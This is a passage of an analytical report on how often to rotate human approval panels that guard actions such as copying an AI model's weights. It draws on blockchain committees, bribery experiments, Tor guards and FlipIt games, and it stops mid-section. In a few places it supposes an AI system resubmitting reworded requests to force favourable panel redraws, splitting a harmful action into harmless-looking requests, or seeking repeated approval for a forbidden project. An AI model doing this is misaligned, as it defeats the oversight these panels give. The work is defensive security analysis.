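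In Hybrid Consensus, computers earn seats on a committee by adding blocks to a blockchain, and a new committee takes over each time the chain has grown by a set number of blocks. The most recent blocks can still change, so the protocol ignores them when it chooses members. Future members' identities are therefore public while the protocol waits for their blocks to become final. Pass and Shi prove the protocol secure if τ, the time needed to corrupt a member, exceeds a constant times the number of blocks per committee times the longest possible network delay. A committee's term is proportional to the same product, so corruption must take longer than some multiple of a term. They don't say what the multiple is, or how long it would be in hours.

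They also consider an adversary who eventually corrupts a whole former committee and uses its keys to sign a false version of the past, which would mislead any computer that joined later. To prevent this, each committee signs a fingerprint of its decisions at the end of its term and records it permanently on the blockchain, so that conflicting signatures come too late. A company faces the same danger if a former approver can still sign a backdated approval. It should cancel approvers' signing rights when they leave and keep a record that nobody can alter. Otherwise, an attacker will still have time to win them over after their term ends.

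*Solida* shortens the notice period because the current committee votes directly on each new member, without waiting for blocks to become final. It also replaces one member at a time, always the longest-serving. This can help a panel of people too. Suppose the company replaces one of its five approvers every fifth of a term. If grooming always takes six months, terms of almost ten months are now safe, because an attacker needs three captured members at once and the third-longest-serving member has never served more than six months. In the exponential model with a term of G, the risk stays between 14% and 36%, whereas replacing everyone together makes it climb from zero to 74% each term. A weakness of this rule, according to the sharding survey, is that the attacker knows the newest members will stay longest and can concentrate on them.

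All these designs assume that corrupting a member takes at least a fixed amount of time, so a single faster method would break their proofs even if most attacks took months. Solida acknowledges that it "remains to be examined" whether an attacker really needs longer than a member's term to corrupt that member. The sharding survey, written several years later, lists the corruption time as a subject for future research.

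In Anikina and colleagues (2023), groups of witness computers drift over time in response to a stream of random numbers. The drift has to continue long enough for an attacker to lose track of who will be chosen. In an example with 1,024 computers and 1,000 messages a second, this takes about ten hours. The design requires that corrupting a computer take at least twice as long, 20 hours or more, because the same witnesses are needed again later to help reveal a random number they had kept secret.

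An engineer can use this result to work out how slow the attacker must be for the protocol to work, but the paper includes no measurements of how slow attackers are. Twenty hours may be plausible for breaking into a well-defended computer, but it is very little time to turn a stranger into an accomplice. No practical term is short enough to stop a forged instruction, so a company that also fears forgery needs a separate defence, such as calling the supposed sender back.

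### Does rotation break up corrupt relationships?

Rotation imposes a deadline and may also make corruption less attractive. An official who won't see the same briber again can't expect further payments. The briber can't reward loyalty, or withhold future bribes from an official who takes the money and does nothing for it.

Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested this idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, after the German government had decided to rotate staff in posts prone to corruption. Participants, mostly students, played 30 rounds as either a firm or a public official, although the instructions described the roles neutrally and never mentioned bribery. In each round, the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the game's currency, for a fee of two talers. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered. Both players then had a 0.3% chance of being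 disqualified and losing everything they had earned.

The official then chose between two decisions. The honest one gave the firm and the official 36 talers each. The corrupt one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other participants three talers. A purely selfish official would keep the bribe and decide honestly, so the firm would have no reason to pay. Bribery could therefore work only if the firm trusted the official to make the corrupt decision in return.

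Abbink rematched 54 participants at random in every round and compared them with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment, who had stayed together for all 30 rounds.

| | Fixed pairs | Random rematching |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

In Abbink's 2004 study, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, rotation cut firms' average bribe offer by 44% and corrupt decisions by two thirds. Officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour, but no more likely to refuse the bribe.

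A panel would magnify an effect of this size. If each of five approvers gave in independently at the rate for fixed pairs, an attacker would capture the panel 38% of the time, compared with 2.3% at the rate for rematched pairs. This is only an illustration, because student officials who sacrifice six talers are a poor guide to how often a vetted employee would help steal a model's weights. The two groups also came from different experiments, so Abbink did not randomly assign people to them.

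More importantly, the experiment doesn't test the race between T and G. A bribe could work within a single round, so the grooming time was effectively zero. A model based only on the deadline would therefore predict no benefit from rotation. Rotation helped because it removed the continuing relationship. A company could expect a similar benefit against an attacker who needs a series of favours or pays in instalments. It should expect less if the attacker needs one approval and can pay on delivery, and probably nothing if the attacker deceives or blackmails its targets.

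Later experiments had mixed results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned the favour for a bribe less often when they dealt with strangers. German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes in response, but Chinese firms' offers didn't change significantly. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour, which removed one source of distrust. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions. This suggests that rotating a panel may not reduce the number of attempts to bribe its members, even where it makes those attempts less successful.

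*Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* used a modified version of Abbink's game and, contrary to the original, reports less bribery without rotation than with it. The experiment also varied the number of rounds between rotations, the closest any of these studies comes to varying term length, and found that it made no difference. The case for short terms therefore rests mainly on the deadline they impose on the attacker, and a company shouldn't count on rotation to make its approvers harder to bribe. It also shouldn't simply choose the shortest term it can manage, since every new draw gives the attacker another chance at a favorable panel.

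## Can rotating approvers too often help the attacker?

Rotation can help an attacker who has already captured people in the pool and can wait. Replacing the panel interrupts any grooming in progress, but each replacement is another random draw, and sooner or later a draw will include three captured people. The safest term must be short enough to limit grooming and long enough to limit the number of draws.

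### The cost of each new draw

Suppose the attacker has captured ten of the 100 people in the pool and recruits nobody else. A single draw produces a captured panel 0.66% of the time. If the company draws a new panel every week, the chance that at least one of the year's 52 panels is captured is 29%. In general, if q is the chance for one draw, the chance for at least one captured panel in R independent draws is

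1 − (1 − q)ᴿ

The number of draws until the first captured panel follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/q. *Ebb-and-Flow Protocols* (2020), an analysis of blockchain designs, uses the same result for an adversary who waits for a period in which an attack is possible. In the running example the mean is 151 draws, which take almost 13 years with monthly panels, 2.9 years with weekly panels and five months with daily ones. The attacker has an even chance of capturing at least one panel within 104 draws, or two years of weekly panels.

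Anikina and colleagues call this a passive attack because the attacker waits until a committee happens to contain enough of its computers. Waiting also carries little risk of exposure when the approvers are people, because the attacker approaches nobody new.

Blockchains can redraw far more often because their committees are large enough to make q tiny. *An n/2 Byzantine node tolerate Blockchain Sharding approach* (2020) calculates that a system that redraws every 30 minutes, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per draw, would last about 57 years. At that pace, our panel of five would last about three days. Mariani and colleagues note that Algorand changes its committee within seconds, but Anikina and colleagues say it needs a committee of about 2,000 if a fifth of the participants are corrupt. A company can't seat 2,000 approvers, so it has to limit the number of draws.

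### Balancing redraws against grooming

Now suppose the attacker also grooms every panel. It starts grooming all five members on the first day of the term, and each would eventually give in, after six months on average. Ten percent of the pool is already captured at every draw, and the attacker succeeds if it has a captured panel at any time in the year.

If c = m/N is the captured share of the pool, the chance that a given panel member is captured on the last day of the term is

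x = 1 − (1 − c)e^(−T/G)

Given x, the binomial formula gives Q, the chance that at least three of the five approvers are captured. If each panel serves for T years, there are 1/T panels a year, so the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − Q)^(1/T). For monthly terms, x is 23.8% and Q is 9.1%, so the risk over a year's twelve panels is 68%.

| Term | Redraws only, no grooming | Exponential grooming | Three-stage grooming |
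|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.9% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Three months | 3.4% | 88% | 42% |
| One month | 10% | 68% | 14% |
| Two weeks | 20% | 61% | 21% |
| One week | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| One day | 96% | 97% | 96% |

With exponential grooming, the risk is lowest for a term of about 12 days, and any term between a week and a month comes within eight percentage points of that minimum. The choice matters more if grooming has three stages. The best term is then about a month, and a company that switches to weekly panels to be safe raises its yearly risk from 14% to 36%. Few people give in within a month when grooming takes several steps, so weekly panels prevent little grooming and add 40 draws a year.

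The table uses two approximations. First, the binomial formula slightly overstates the risk for a fresh panel (0.86% instead of 0.66%). An exact calculation lowers the weekly figure in the exponential column from 64% to 60% and the daily figure from 97% to 94%, but the best term is still between one and two weeks. Second, the table assumes that the captured share of the pool stays constant, which can't be right for long if captured approvers return to the pool.

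The grooming columns also assume that the attacker makes 60 approaches a year with monthly panels and 260 with weekly panels, compared with a budget of ten in the running example. A human recruiter facing short terms is probably better described by the column without grooming, where longer terms look better.

Operators of the Internet Computer, a blockchain network that runs software on small groups of computers, have argued about the same trade-off. In *Shuffling node memberships of subnets*, diegop asked whether constant shuffling would eventually give some group a malicious supermajority. Another participant objected that fixed groups give their operators unlimited time to find each other and collude. A later contributor added that a bad group would exist only briefly if the network kept shuffling.

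That last argument holds if the attacker needs lasting control or has to act on a particular day. With weekly panels and exponential grooming, an attacker who must act on a date fixed in advance has at most a 1.9% chance of success, while one who can wait all year has a 64% chance. Copying a model's weights takes only one approval, so capturing a single weekly panel is enough.

### How the best term changes

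A rough formula for the best term follows from the case where c and T/G are both small. Then x is about c + T/G, and Q is roughly proportional to xᵏ. Captured panels therefore appear at a rate proportional to (c + T/G)ᵏ/T. This is large for very short terms, because of the division by T, and for long ones, because of the power k. Setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum:

T = cG/(k − 1)

In the running example this is 0.1 × 6 months / 2, or about nine days, while the full calculation gives 12 days. The next table gives the full calculation's best term for other values of m and G, with the yearly risk in brackets.

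| Mean grooming time | 5 captured of 100 | 10 captured of 100 | 20 captured of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 days (43%) | 6 days (85%) | 18 days (99%) |
| 6 months | 5 days (25%) | 12 days (61%) | 5 weeks (92%) |
| 12 months | 11 days (13%) | 25 days (37%) | 10 weeks (72%) |

A company that learns its pool contains more captured people, but can't tell who they are, should rotate its panels more slowly, because each redraw is more likely to produce a captured panel. With two or fewer captured people in the pool, a redraw alone can never produce a captured panel, so shorter terms are always better in this model.

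A company won't know m, the number of captured people, but a wrong guess adds fairly little risk. If it chooses a five-day term because it believes five people are captured, and the true number is ten, its yearly risk is 69% instead of the lowest achievable 61%. Finding half of the captured people would help much more, cutting the risk from 61% to 25%.

### Tor's changing guards

Tor, an anonymity network, has had to choose how often to rotate. It sends each user's traffic through a chain of volunteer-run relays, and the user keeps the same first relay, called a guard, for some time. An attacker who controls the guard can see who the user is, and one who also controls the last relay can match the traffic at both ends. *Better guard rotation parameters* (Dingledine, 2011) explains that a user who picked new relays for every connection would eventually pick the attacker's relays as both first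 and last. Keeping the same guard limits that risk.

The attacker needs only one hostile guard, so k = 1. Our formula then has no finite answer, and in the exponential model a longer term is always safer. Rotating more often doesn't reduce exposure to grooming, because someone is always serving, but each change adds another chance of drawing a hostile guard.

Tor users at first kept three guards for 30 to 60 days each. Dingledine, Hopper and colleagues proposed a single guard for nine months in *One Fast Guard for Life (or 9 months)*. They cite a simulation in which an attacker added one corrupt guard to the network. Under the existing rotation policy, 14% of users picked it within three months. If users changed guards only when one became unavailable, 10% had used it within eight months.

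Rotation gives a user with a bad guard a chance to escape it, a benefit that our yearly risk ignores. Dingledine and colleagues point out that this helps little if one exposure already reveals the user's habits, but helps more if those habits change. Similarly, replacing a captured panel helps a company if the damage builds up over many approvals, but comes too late if the first approval releases the weights.

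*Raise our guard rotation period* (asn, 2015) also reported the opposite objection to the proposal, a colleague's concern that nine-month guards would make certain attacks much more plausible. The Tor Project's *Appendices* now suggests 120 days, and describes its suggested values as arbitrary.

Tor combines long and short terms for websites that hide their location. The Tor Project's *Full Vanguards* describes two extra layers of relays behind the guard. Relays serve for 45 days on average in one layer and 31.5 hours in the other. An attacker who controls 1% of the network and waits for its relays to be drawn has an even chance of entering the short-lived layer after about 16 days, but only after 2.2 years for the long-lived one. Breaking into a relay also takes time, and a relay in the short-lived layer will probably have left before the attacker succeeds. The attacker therefore has to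 wait to be drawn into the short-lived layer and break into a relay in the long-lived one.

Both terms have grown since *Defending Against Guard Discovery Attacks using Vanguards* (Kadianakis and Perry, 2015) proposed averages of about 11 days and 12 hours. These terms depend on assumptions about how quickly an attacker can break into a relay, so they are a precedent for the trade-off rather than a measurement of the best term.

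### When captured approvers return to the pool

Our calculation holds the number of captured people at ten, but that number would soon grow. If grooming time is exponentially distributed with a mean of six months, uncaptured panel members are captured at a rate of two per person-year. On average, 4.5 of the five seats start with an uncaptured member, so the attacker gains about nine people in the first year. Each of them returns to the pool at the end of the term.

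Let ρ be the yearly rate at which a captured person recovers or leaves, with an uncaptured person taking the place of anyone who leaves. For terms much shorter than G, the number of captured people changes each year by

(n/G)(1 − m/N) − ρm

If nobody recovers or leaves, m rises from ten to about 19 after one year and 45 after five, and eventually approaches 100. Shorter terms don't slow this rise, because five people are always serving and the same grooming is spread over more people. If grooming happened in stages, shorter terms would slow the rise, but only if the attacker dropped each target when their term ended.

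With recovery, m settles where the two parts of the expression cancel out:

m = N/(1 + ρNG/n)

In the running example, NG/n is ten years, so m = 100/(1 + 10ρ). The pool stays at ten captured people only if each remains captured for about 13 months on average. If they remain captured for two years, the pool settles at 17, and if they remain captured for six months, it settles at about five.

An attacker with the running example's budget captures only about three people a year, so it can hold ten at once only if each stays captured for more than three years. This is plausible for someone who is blackmailed, but less so for someone persuaded by a clever argument.

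A company can raise ρ by imposing a cooling-off period, during which former approvers can't serve again. This helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as captured people recovering. If they recover at a rate of 0.9 a year, 64% are still captured after six months and 41% after a year. The rule also shrinks the pool. With monthly panels and a six-month cooling-off period, 30 people are ineligible at any time. If the attacker's ten people are all among the other 70, the risk that a single draw produces a captured panel rises from 0.66% to 1.9%.

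Vetting approvers before they return to the pool can remove captured people directly. Suppose each check catches a captured person with probability d, and the company replaces everyone it catches with someone uncaptured. If g is the chance that an uncaptured approver gives in during a term, the captured share of the pool settles at

c = (1 − d)g/(d + g − dg)

With d = 0.3, this is 26% for monthly panels and 8% for weekly ones. Shorter terms look better here only because they bring 260 checks a year instead of 60, and each check has an independent 30% chance of success in the formula. But someone who fooled an interviewer last month will probably fool the same interviewer again. If the company can do only 60 thorough checks a year, weekly panels won't remove captured people any faster.

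### When the attacker can ask for another draw

So far, the number of draws has depended on a fixed schedule. A company can instead draw a new panel for every request, which leaves almost no time for grooming, but then anyone who can submit requests can also cause draws. With ten captured people in the pool, an attacker who keeps resubmitting a refused request has a 6.4% chance of success within ten submissions. Within 100 submissions the chance is 49%, the same as for the corrupt administrator who secretly reruns the lottery. A person who submitted the same request 100 times would attract attention, but an AI system that files routine requests all day could spread 100 variations among them.

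By resubmitting, the attacker can also exploit honest mistakes. If uncaptured approvers wrongly approve a harmful request 5% of the time, the attacker's chance of success rises to 2.2% per submission and 20% over ten submissions.

Courts that assign judges by lot face this problem. The League of Women Voters' *Judge Shopping* describes people who file several lawsuits with the same claims in the hope that one reaches the judge they want, then drop the rest. Fackrell recounts a case in which a law firm dropped most of the defendants from an intellectual property suit and sued them again, without telling either the old judge or the new one. The firm's lawyers admitted that they expected the first judge to demand a larger bond than others would. Another judge now requires such plaintiffs to disclose whether they have sued any of the defendants before over the same claims.

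Some courts cancel the benefit of the new draw by sending a refiled case back to its original judge. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit allows district courts to do this. In the case it was deciding (text on FindLaw), a plaintiff had dropped a suit and refiled it in state court the next day. The defendants moved it to federal court, where the lottery assigned it to a different judge, and the two judges agreed to return it to the first. The Fifth Circuit also mentions the "two-dismissal rule", under which a plaintiff who voluntarily drops the same claim a second time generally can't bring it again.

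If the draw depends on what the request says, an attacker may be able to try many draws before submitting anything. Dryja, Liu and Narula (2020), in *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries*, call this "vote grinding". In some blockchain designs, the content of a proposal helps determine who may vote on it, so an adversary can privately test many versions and submit the one that favors its own members. Their design instead bases the draw on the time period and the committee's role. A company should likewise make sure that the wording of a request doesn't affect its draw.

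Attackers can also force a redraw by making a panel fail. Dryja and colleagues describe an adversary that blocks messages until repeated elections produce committees it controls, and Dingledine describes hostile Tor relays that break any connection they can't exploit, so the user must choose again. A captured approver could do the same by calling in sick whenever too few other captured people are on the panel. To limit this, the company can replace only the missing person and count every redraw towards a fixed maximum.

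*SoK* (2024), a survey of blockchains that divide their work among committees, warns that an adversary can keep leaving and rejoining until it lands in the committee it wants, even if the committees never rotate. In *Commensal Cuckoo*, Sen and Freedman design a system to withstand an adversary that keeps rejoining to gather its computers in one group. A company should therefore not let approvers resign from one panel and immediately become eligible for another.

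A cap on resubmissions limits the attacker's chance of success to the number of permitted draws times q. With one resubmission, for example, the total risk is 1.3%. The cap works only if the company recognises a reworded request as the same one, which may be hard if an AI system can split a harmful action into several harmless-looking requests.

The company can also require a second, independently drawn panel to confirm every approval. With ten captured people in the pool, the chance that both panels are captured is 0.0044%, or about one in 22,700. This protection depends on restarting the whole request whenever the second panel refuses. If the company redraws only the second panel, the attacker can wait for one captured panel and then for another, which takes about 300 draws on average.

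Both rules also burden people with legitimate requests. If each panel wrongly refuses 5% of them, two panels together refuse almost 10%, so the company will want some form of appeal. It can let the requester return to the same panel with new evidence, which gives a legitimate request a second hearing without letting an attacker draw a new panel.

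## What happens when attacker and defender both choose how fast to act?

In the calculations so far, the company chooses the length of a term, but the attacker's effort is fixed. An attacker who sees a new panel every month might work faster, or might decide that the attack is no longer worth the effort. Game theorists model this by letting both sides choose how fast to act, and for slow, hidden attacks they often start from a game called FlipIt.

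### From one password to a panel

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes two players who compete for one resource, such as a password. Each has a button that gives them control immediately, whoever held it before. In the paper's example, each press costs as much as one second of control is worth. Neither player sees the other's presses, so a player finds out who held the resource only by pressing. A player's payoff is the share of time they hold the resource minus the cost of their presses.

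*FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues) extends the game to several resources, where the attacker must control either all of them or just one. *Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2015) covers the cases in between, where the attacker must control any k of n.

For a panel, each resource is an approver's seat. The attacker moves by capturing the person in the seat, and the company moves by putting someone new there, which is called a reset. The game assumes the new person is always uncaptured.

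### Replacing everyone at once

Suppose the attacker captures λ people a year, one after another, and never targets someone it has already captured. The company replaces the whole panel μ times a year on average. The time between captures and the length of a term both follow exponential distributions. An attacker who makes ten attempts a year with a 30% success rate has λ = 3. If terms last four months on average, μ is also 3.

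Leslie and colleagues show that the attacker then holds the panel for this share of the time:

(λ/(λ+μ))ᵏ

This follows from listing every capture and replacement in order. Each new entry is a capture with probability λ/(λ+μ), regardless of earlier entries. The attacker holds the panel whenever the last k entries are all captures, because any replacement resets the count to zero. In the example, captures and replacements are equally likely, so the share is 1/2³, or 12.5%. It falls to 0.8% with an average term of one month and rises to 42% with an average term of one year.

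The size of the panel, n, doesn't appear in the formula because the attacker works on one person at a time. It needs three captures between replacements, and makes them at the same speed, whether the panel has five seats or 50. Extra seats do help an attacker who can groom everyone in parallel. If the average grooming time equals the average term, that attacker holds a three-of-three panel 25% of the time and a three-of-five panel 50% of the time.

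### When the attack stops paying

In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues give a simple example of deterrence with a single resource. A company has 10,000 cryptographic keys. Stealing them all costs the attacker $10,000 and earns $40,000 a year for as long as the keys work, so the attacker needs three months to break even. If the company changes the keys slightly more often than every three months, a rational attacker gives up. These changes cost about $4 per key per year.

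With a panel, the attacker has to pay for several captures before it earns anything. Let A be the cost of one capture divided by the value to the attacker of controlling the panel for a year. Let D be the cost of replacing the whole panel divided by the value to the company of a year with an uncaptured panel. The payoffs are

Attacker: (λ/(λ+μ))ᵏ − Aλ

Company: 1 − (λ/(λ+μ))ᵏ − Dμ

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own speed. Setting the derivative of each payoff to zero gives

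kμλᵏ⁻¹/(λ+μ)ᵏ⁺¹ = A

kλᵏ/(λ+μ)ᵏ⁺¹ = D

Dividing the first equation by the second gives μ/λ = A/D. If we call this cost ratio w, the attacker holds the panel for 1/(1+w)ᵏ of the time, and its payoff is

(1 − (k − 1)w)/(1 + w)ᵏ⁺¹

This is positive only if w is below 1/(k − 1), which is 1/2 for a threshold of three. Otherwise the attacker would rather do nothing. With that threshold, if both sides value control of the panel equally, the attacker attacks only when capturing one approver costs less than half as much as replacing all five.

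The attacker still holds the panel about 30% of the time when w is just below the limit of 1/2, so its success doesn't fade gradually as w approaches that limit. A company that narrowly fails the condition could therefore have a badly compromised panel.

Above the limit, Leslie and colleagues treat the outcome as one in which the attacker stays out and the defender keeps moving at some minimum rate. But this is stable only if the minimum is high enough, because an attacker who has left will return if the company relaxes. The attack is unprofitable at every speed if

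μ ≥ (k − 1)ᵏ⁻¹/(kᵏA)

For a single approver this is 1/A, the same rate as in the key example. For a threshold of three it is about 0.15/A, so the company can replace its panel about seven times less often. (Leslie and colleagues give a more cautious bound, which works out at about 0.19/A.)

Suppose each attempt costs $150,000, so a capture costs $500,000 on average, and a year of control is worth $10 million to the attacker. Then A is 0.05, and the company needs to replace the panel about three times a year. If a year of control is worth $100 million, the company needs to replace the panel 30 times a year, or every 12 days. In the $10 million case, if the company saw no attacks and lengthened terms to a year, an attacker who captured the panel three times a year would make a profit of about $2.7 million annually. To deter attackers, the company has to keep replacing the panel even when it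 sees no attacks.

It also helps the defender if attackers know the schedule. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015) study a related game in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, and note that the defender can earn more by announcing its strategy first than when both sides choose at the same time.

### Does a larger panel deter more?

When the attacker must capture every member of the panel, Leslie and colleagues conclude that adding members is sure to deter the attacker eventually only if the cost of a full reset grows less than proportionally with n. They think this condition is reasonable for a cloud service that an operator can reinstall in one go, but less so when n users have to change their passwords, because of the "social cost".

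Approvers are probably more like the password users. Each new one needs vetting, training and time away from other work, so replacing nine people costs at least about nine times as much as replacing one. If the cost is exactly proportional and both sides value control equally, the attacker does not attack a three-of-five panel when a capture costs more than 2.5 times the cost of replacing one approver. The figure is 2.25 for a five-of-nine panel and never falls below two for larger majority panels. Adding seats without raising the threshold makes the attacker harder to deter, and the figure for a three-of-nine panel is 4.5.

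### Replacing one member at a time

Leslie and colleagues also analyse a game in which each reset covers a single seat. Both sides pick seats at random, and λ and μ now count individual seats. Each seat is captured for a fraction λ/(λ+μ) of the time, independently of the others, so the number of captured seats follows a binomial distribution. They found no general formula for the equilibrium and computed it numerically.

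A fair comparison of the two methods replaces the same number of people under each. Three full replacements a year bring in 15 new approvers, the same number as 15 single replacements. With 15 single replacements and three captures a year, each seat is captured one sixth of the time, and the attacker holds at least three of the five seats only 3.5% of the time.

This makes staggered replacement look better than it is, because the attacker wastes some of its effort on people it has already captured. A real attacker would know who they are. If it approaches only the others, the probability that the panel has i captured members is proportional to 1/i!, and the attacker holds the panel 8.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% under full replacement.

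| Approvals needed, of five | Full replacement | Staggered replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.3% |

On average, about one member is captured under both methods. But the number varies more under full replacement, because the panel is sometimes entirely new and sometimes builds up several captured members before anyone leaves. High counts help an attacker who needs three or more people, while an attacker who needs only one does better when captures are spread out over time. Laszka and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the two extremes, recommending that cryptographic keys be changed at separate times if the attacker needs all of them, and together if it needs just one.

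Even with a threshold of three, staggered replacement loses its advantage over full replacement when the attacker makes more than about 1.8 captures per average term. At three captures per term, the attacker holds the panel 54% of the time under staggered replacement and 42% under full replacement, because only a full replacement reliably removes a captured majority.

### When approvers differ and nobody knows the other side's costs

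In the games above, every seat costs the same to capture. Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, in *Multi-Rate Threshold FlipThem*, give each resource its own costs and let each side choose a separate speed for each one. If the attacker needs every seat, it plays only when

sum over all seats of wᵢ/(1 + wᵢ) < 1

where wᵢ is the cost ratio for seat i. With equal ratios this gives the earlier limit of 1/(n − 1). With unequal ones, a single stubborn approver can protect a panel that requires unanimity. If two of three approvers have a ratio of only 0.2, the attacker still stays out if the third has a ratio above 2. This doesn't carry over to a three-of-five panel, where the attacker can work on the other four, and the paper has no equally simple condition for that case.

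The paper also drops the assumption that each side knows the other's costs. The players repeat the game and respond to the opponent's average observed speed, a method called fictitious play. In the paper's simulations, both sides settled at the calculated equilibrium whenever it gave neither a negative payoff. When it gave the defender a negative payoff, the defender repeatedly dropped out and came back.

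The panel can still be unsafe after play settles down. In the paper's successful example, the attacker needs two of three resources, and the published cost ratios imply that the attacker controls the system about 60% of the time. The method also requires each player to count the opponent's moves after every round. For a company, that means counting how many of its approvers have been captured, and being able to do that would already make the problem much smaller.

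### An attacker who needs only one approval

The payoff is the part of the game that fits our example worst. It measures the share of time a player is in control, whereas our attacker has a one-time goal, copying a model's weights. Van Dijk and colleagues offer FlipIt as a model of attackers who want lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission".

For that attacker, the relevant measure is the time until it first controls the panel. With one capture per average term, this takes seven terms on average under full replacement and eight under staggered replacement, or 28 and 32 months in the running example. The drop from 12.5% to 8.0% therefore greatly overstates how much staggering helps, because much of it comes from ending periods of control sooner, after the attacker has already stolen the weights.

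Deterrence is also weaker against an attacker who wants a single approval rather than lasting control. An attacker who values a year of control at $10 million and pays $500,000 per capture should give up if the company replaces its panel every four months. If the attacker instead values a single approval at $10 million, the attack is still very profitable. At three captures a year, it takes seven captures on average, costing $3.5 million. The company would need terms of about six weeks to push the expected cost above $10 million. Even that works only if the attacker can't speed up, because a fast enough attacker needs little more than three captures, however often the company replaces the panel. Replacement is such a strong deterrent in the game because an attacker who wants lasting control has to pay again after every replacement.

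Later versions keep the same kind of payoff. *PoolFlip* (2025) trains learning programs to play a FlipIt-style game, rewarding them for ownership and penalizing them for actions. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an employee who may be malicious, careless or corrupt, and who leaks part of the resource while the other two players compete for it. Although this employee sounds closer to a captured approver, the defender's loss still grows with time and the amount leaked.

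The share of time is a better measure if the attacker needs repeated approval, as an AI system might to keep a forbidden project running.

### Fixed or random dates?

Bowers and colleagues recommend changing passwords at random intervals rather than fixed ones, such as every 90 days. An attacker who learns a fixed schedule can steal the new password right after each change and hold the account almost all the time.

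This advice is wrong for approvers if capturing them takes time. In the game that Zhang and colleagues study, an attack takes a while to succeed, and the attacker sees every reset. Its best response to a regular schedule is to attack immediately after a reset or not at all until the next one. A regular schedule is in turn the defender's best response to that strategy. The attacker gains nothing by knowing the date of the next reset, because it would start at once anyway. (In their game each captured computer pays off separately, so there is no threshold.)

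Fixed terms are considerably safer for a panel than random ones. If every term lasts exactly four months and the attacker makes three captures a year, it holds the panel 2.3% of the time instead of 12.5%, and the average wait for the first captured panel rises from seven terms to about 12. Random terms are occasionally very long, which gives the attacker time to finish. The company should choose people at random but replace them on fixed dates.

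Fixed dates can also reverse the ranking of full and staggered replacement, making staggered replacement the weaker defense. If one member leaves every fifth of a term, an attacker who always works on the newest member holds the panel at least 3.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% under full replacement.

### New approvers and second attempts

A reset in FlipIt always restores the defender's control, but van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variant in which a cheap reset can fail. For instance, patching a computer doesn't remove an attacker who got in through an unknown flaw, but reinstalling its software does. Replacing an approver is more like patching if the pool already contains captured people, because the replacement may be captured too. Under full replacement at random dates, having ten captured people in the pool of 100 raises the attacker's share of time in control from 12.5% to 20%.

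But the game overstates the attacker's share by letting the attacker return to the same person until an attempt succeeds. If the attacker gets only one attempt per approver, as in the running example, it can run out of people to try before the panel changes, and its share falls from 12.5% to 5.4%. Panel size then matters again, even to an attacker that works on one person at a time. If the company adds seats but still requires three approvals, the attacker has more people to try, and its share rises back towards 12.5%.

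## When does adding approvers stop helping?

Adding approvers makes a panel harder to capture only if the company also requires more approvals. Even then, each added approver eventually helps very little, because some attacks fool everyone at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such an attack, each approver is otherwise captured independently 10% of the time, and everyone must approve. A fourth approver then lowers the risk only from 1.10% to 1.01%.

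### Three ways to enlarge a panel

Let q now be the chance that any one panel member is captured, independently of the others. A company that adds members can leave the threshold alone, keep requiring a majority, or require everyone to approve. For q = 0.1, the chances of panel capture are:

| Members | Three approvals needed | Majority needed | Everyone must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
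| 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 7 | 2.6% | 0.27% | 0.00001% |
| 9 | 5.3% | 0.089% | 0.0000001% |

If the threshold stays at three, every new seat helps the attacker. A panel of three contains one group of three people and a panel of ten contains 120, so the risk rises from 0.1% to 7.0%. In the running example, enlarging a known panel from five to ten members raises the risk from 16.3% to 62%. A company could make this mistake without noticing, for example by training more approvers so that three are always on duty.

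Under a majority rule, adding members reduces the risk of capture only if q is below one half. For q = 0.3, the risk falls from 16.3% with five members to 2.6% with 21. For q = 0.6, it rises from 68% to 83%. Condorcet proved the equivalent result for juries in 1785. Adding jurors makes a correct majority verdict more likely if each juror is right more often than wrong, and less likely if each is wrong more often than right.

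These figures assume that the attacker approaches every member. An attacker who can approach only ten people a year can't win the 11 votes needed for a majority of 21. At p = 0.3, this attacker's chance of capturing a known panel is 16.3% with five members, 9.9% with nine and 0.16% with 15. A large majority panel is a very strong defence against an attacker who can approach few people, but a weaker one against a method that reaches every member.

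Requiring unanimous approval reduces the risk fastest, because the risk falls as qⁿ, but every extra member can also hold up legitimate work. If each member is unavailable 5% of the time, a panel of five can act on 77% of requests and a panel of 20 on only 36%. A single captured approver can also block an urgent action, and with five members and q = 0.1, there is a 41% chance that at least one is captured.

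A company can avoid much of this trade-off by adding members and raising the threshold together. In the next table, q is still 0.1 and each member still has a 5% chance of being unavailable.

| Panel | Chance of capture | Chance that too few members are available |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 0.38% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

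A five-of-seven panel is harder to capture than a four-of-five panel and can act more often. If approvers were really independent, a company could make the risk as small as it liked by continuing to enlarge the panel and require more approvals.

### How quickly the required size grows

The closer q is to the threshold, the more members a panel needs. These are the smallest majority panels with a risk below 1%, if the company draws them from a very large pool:

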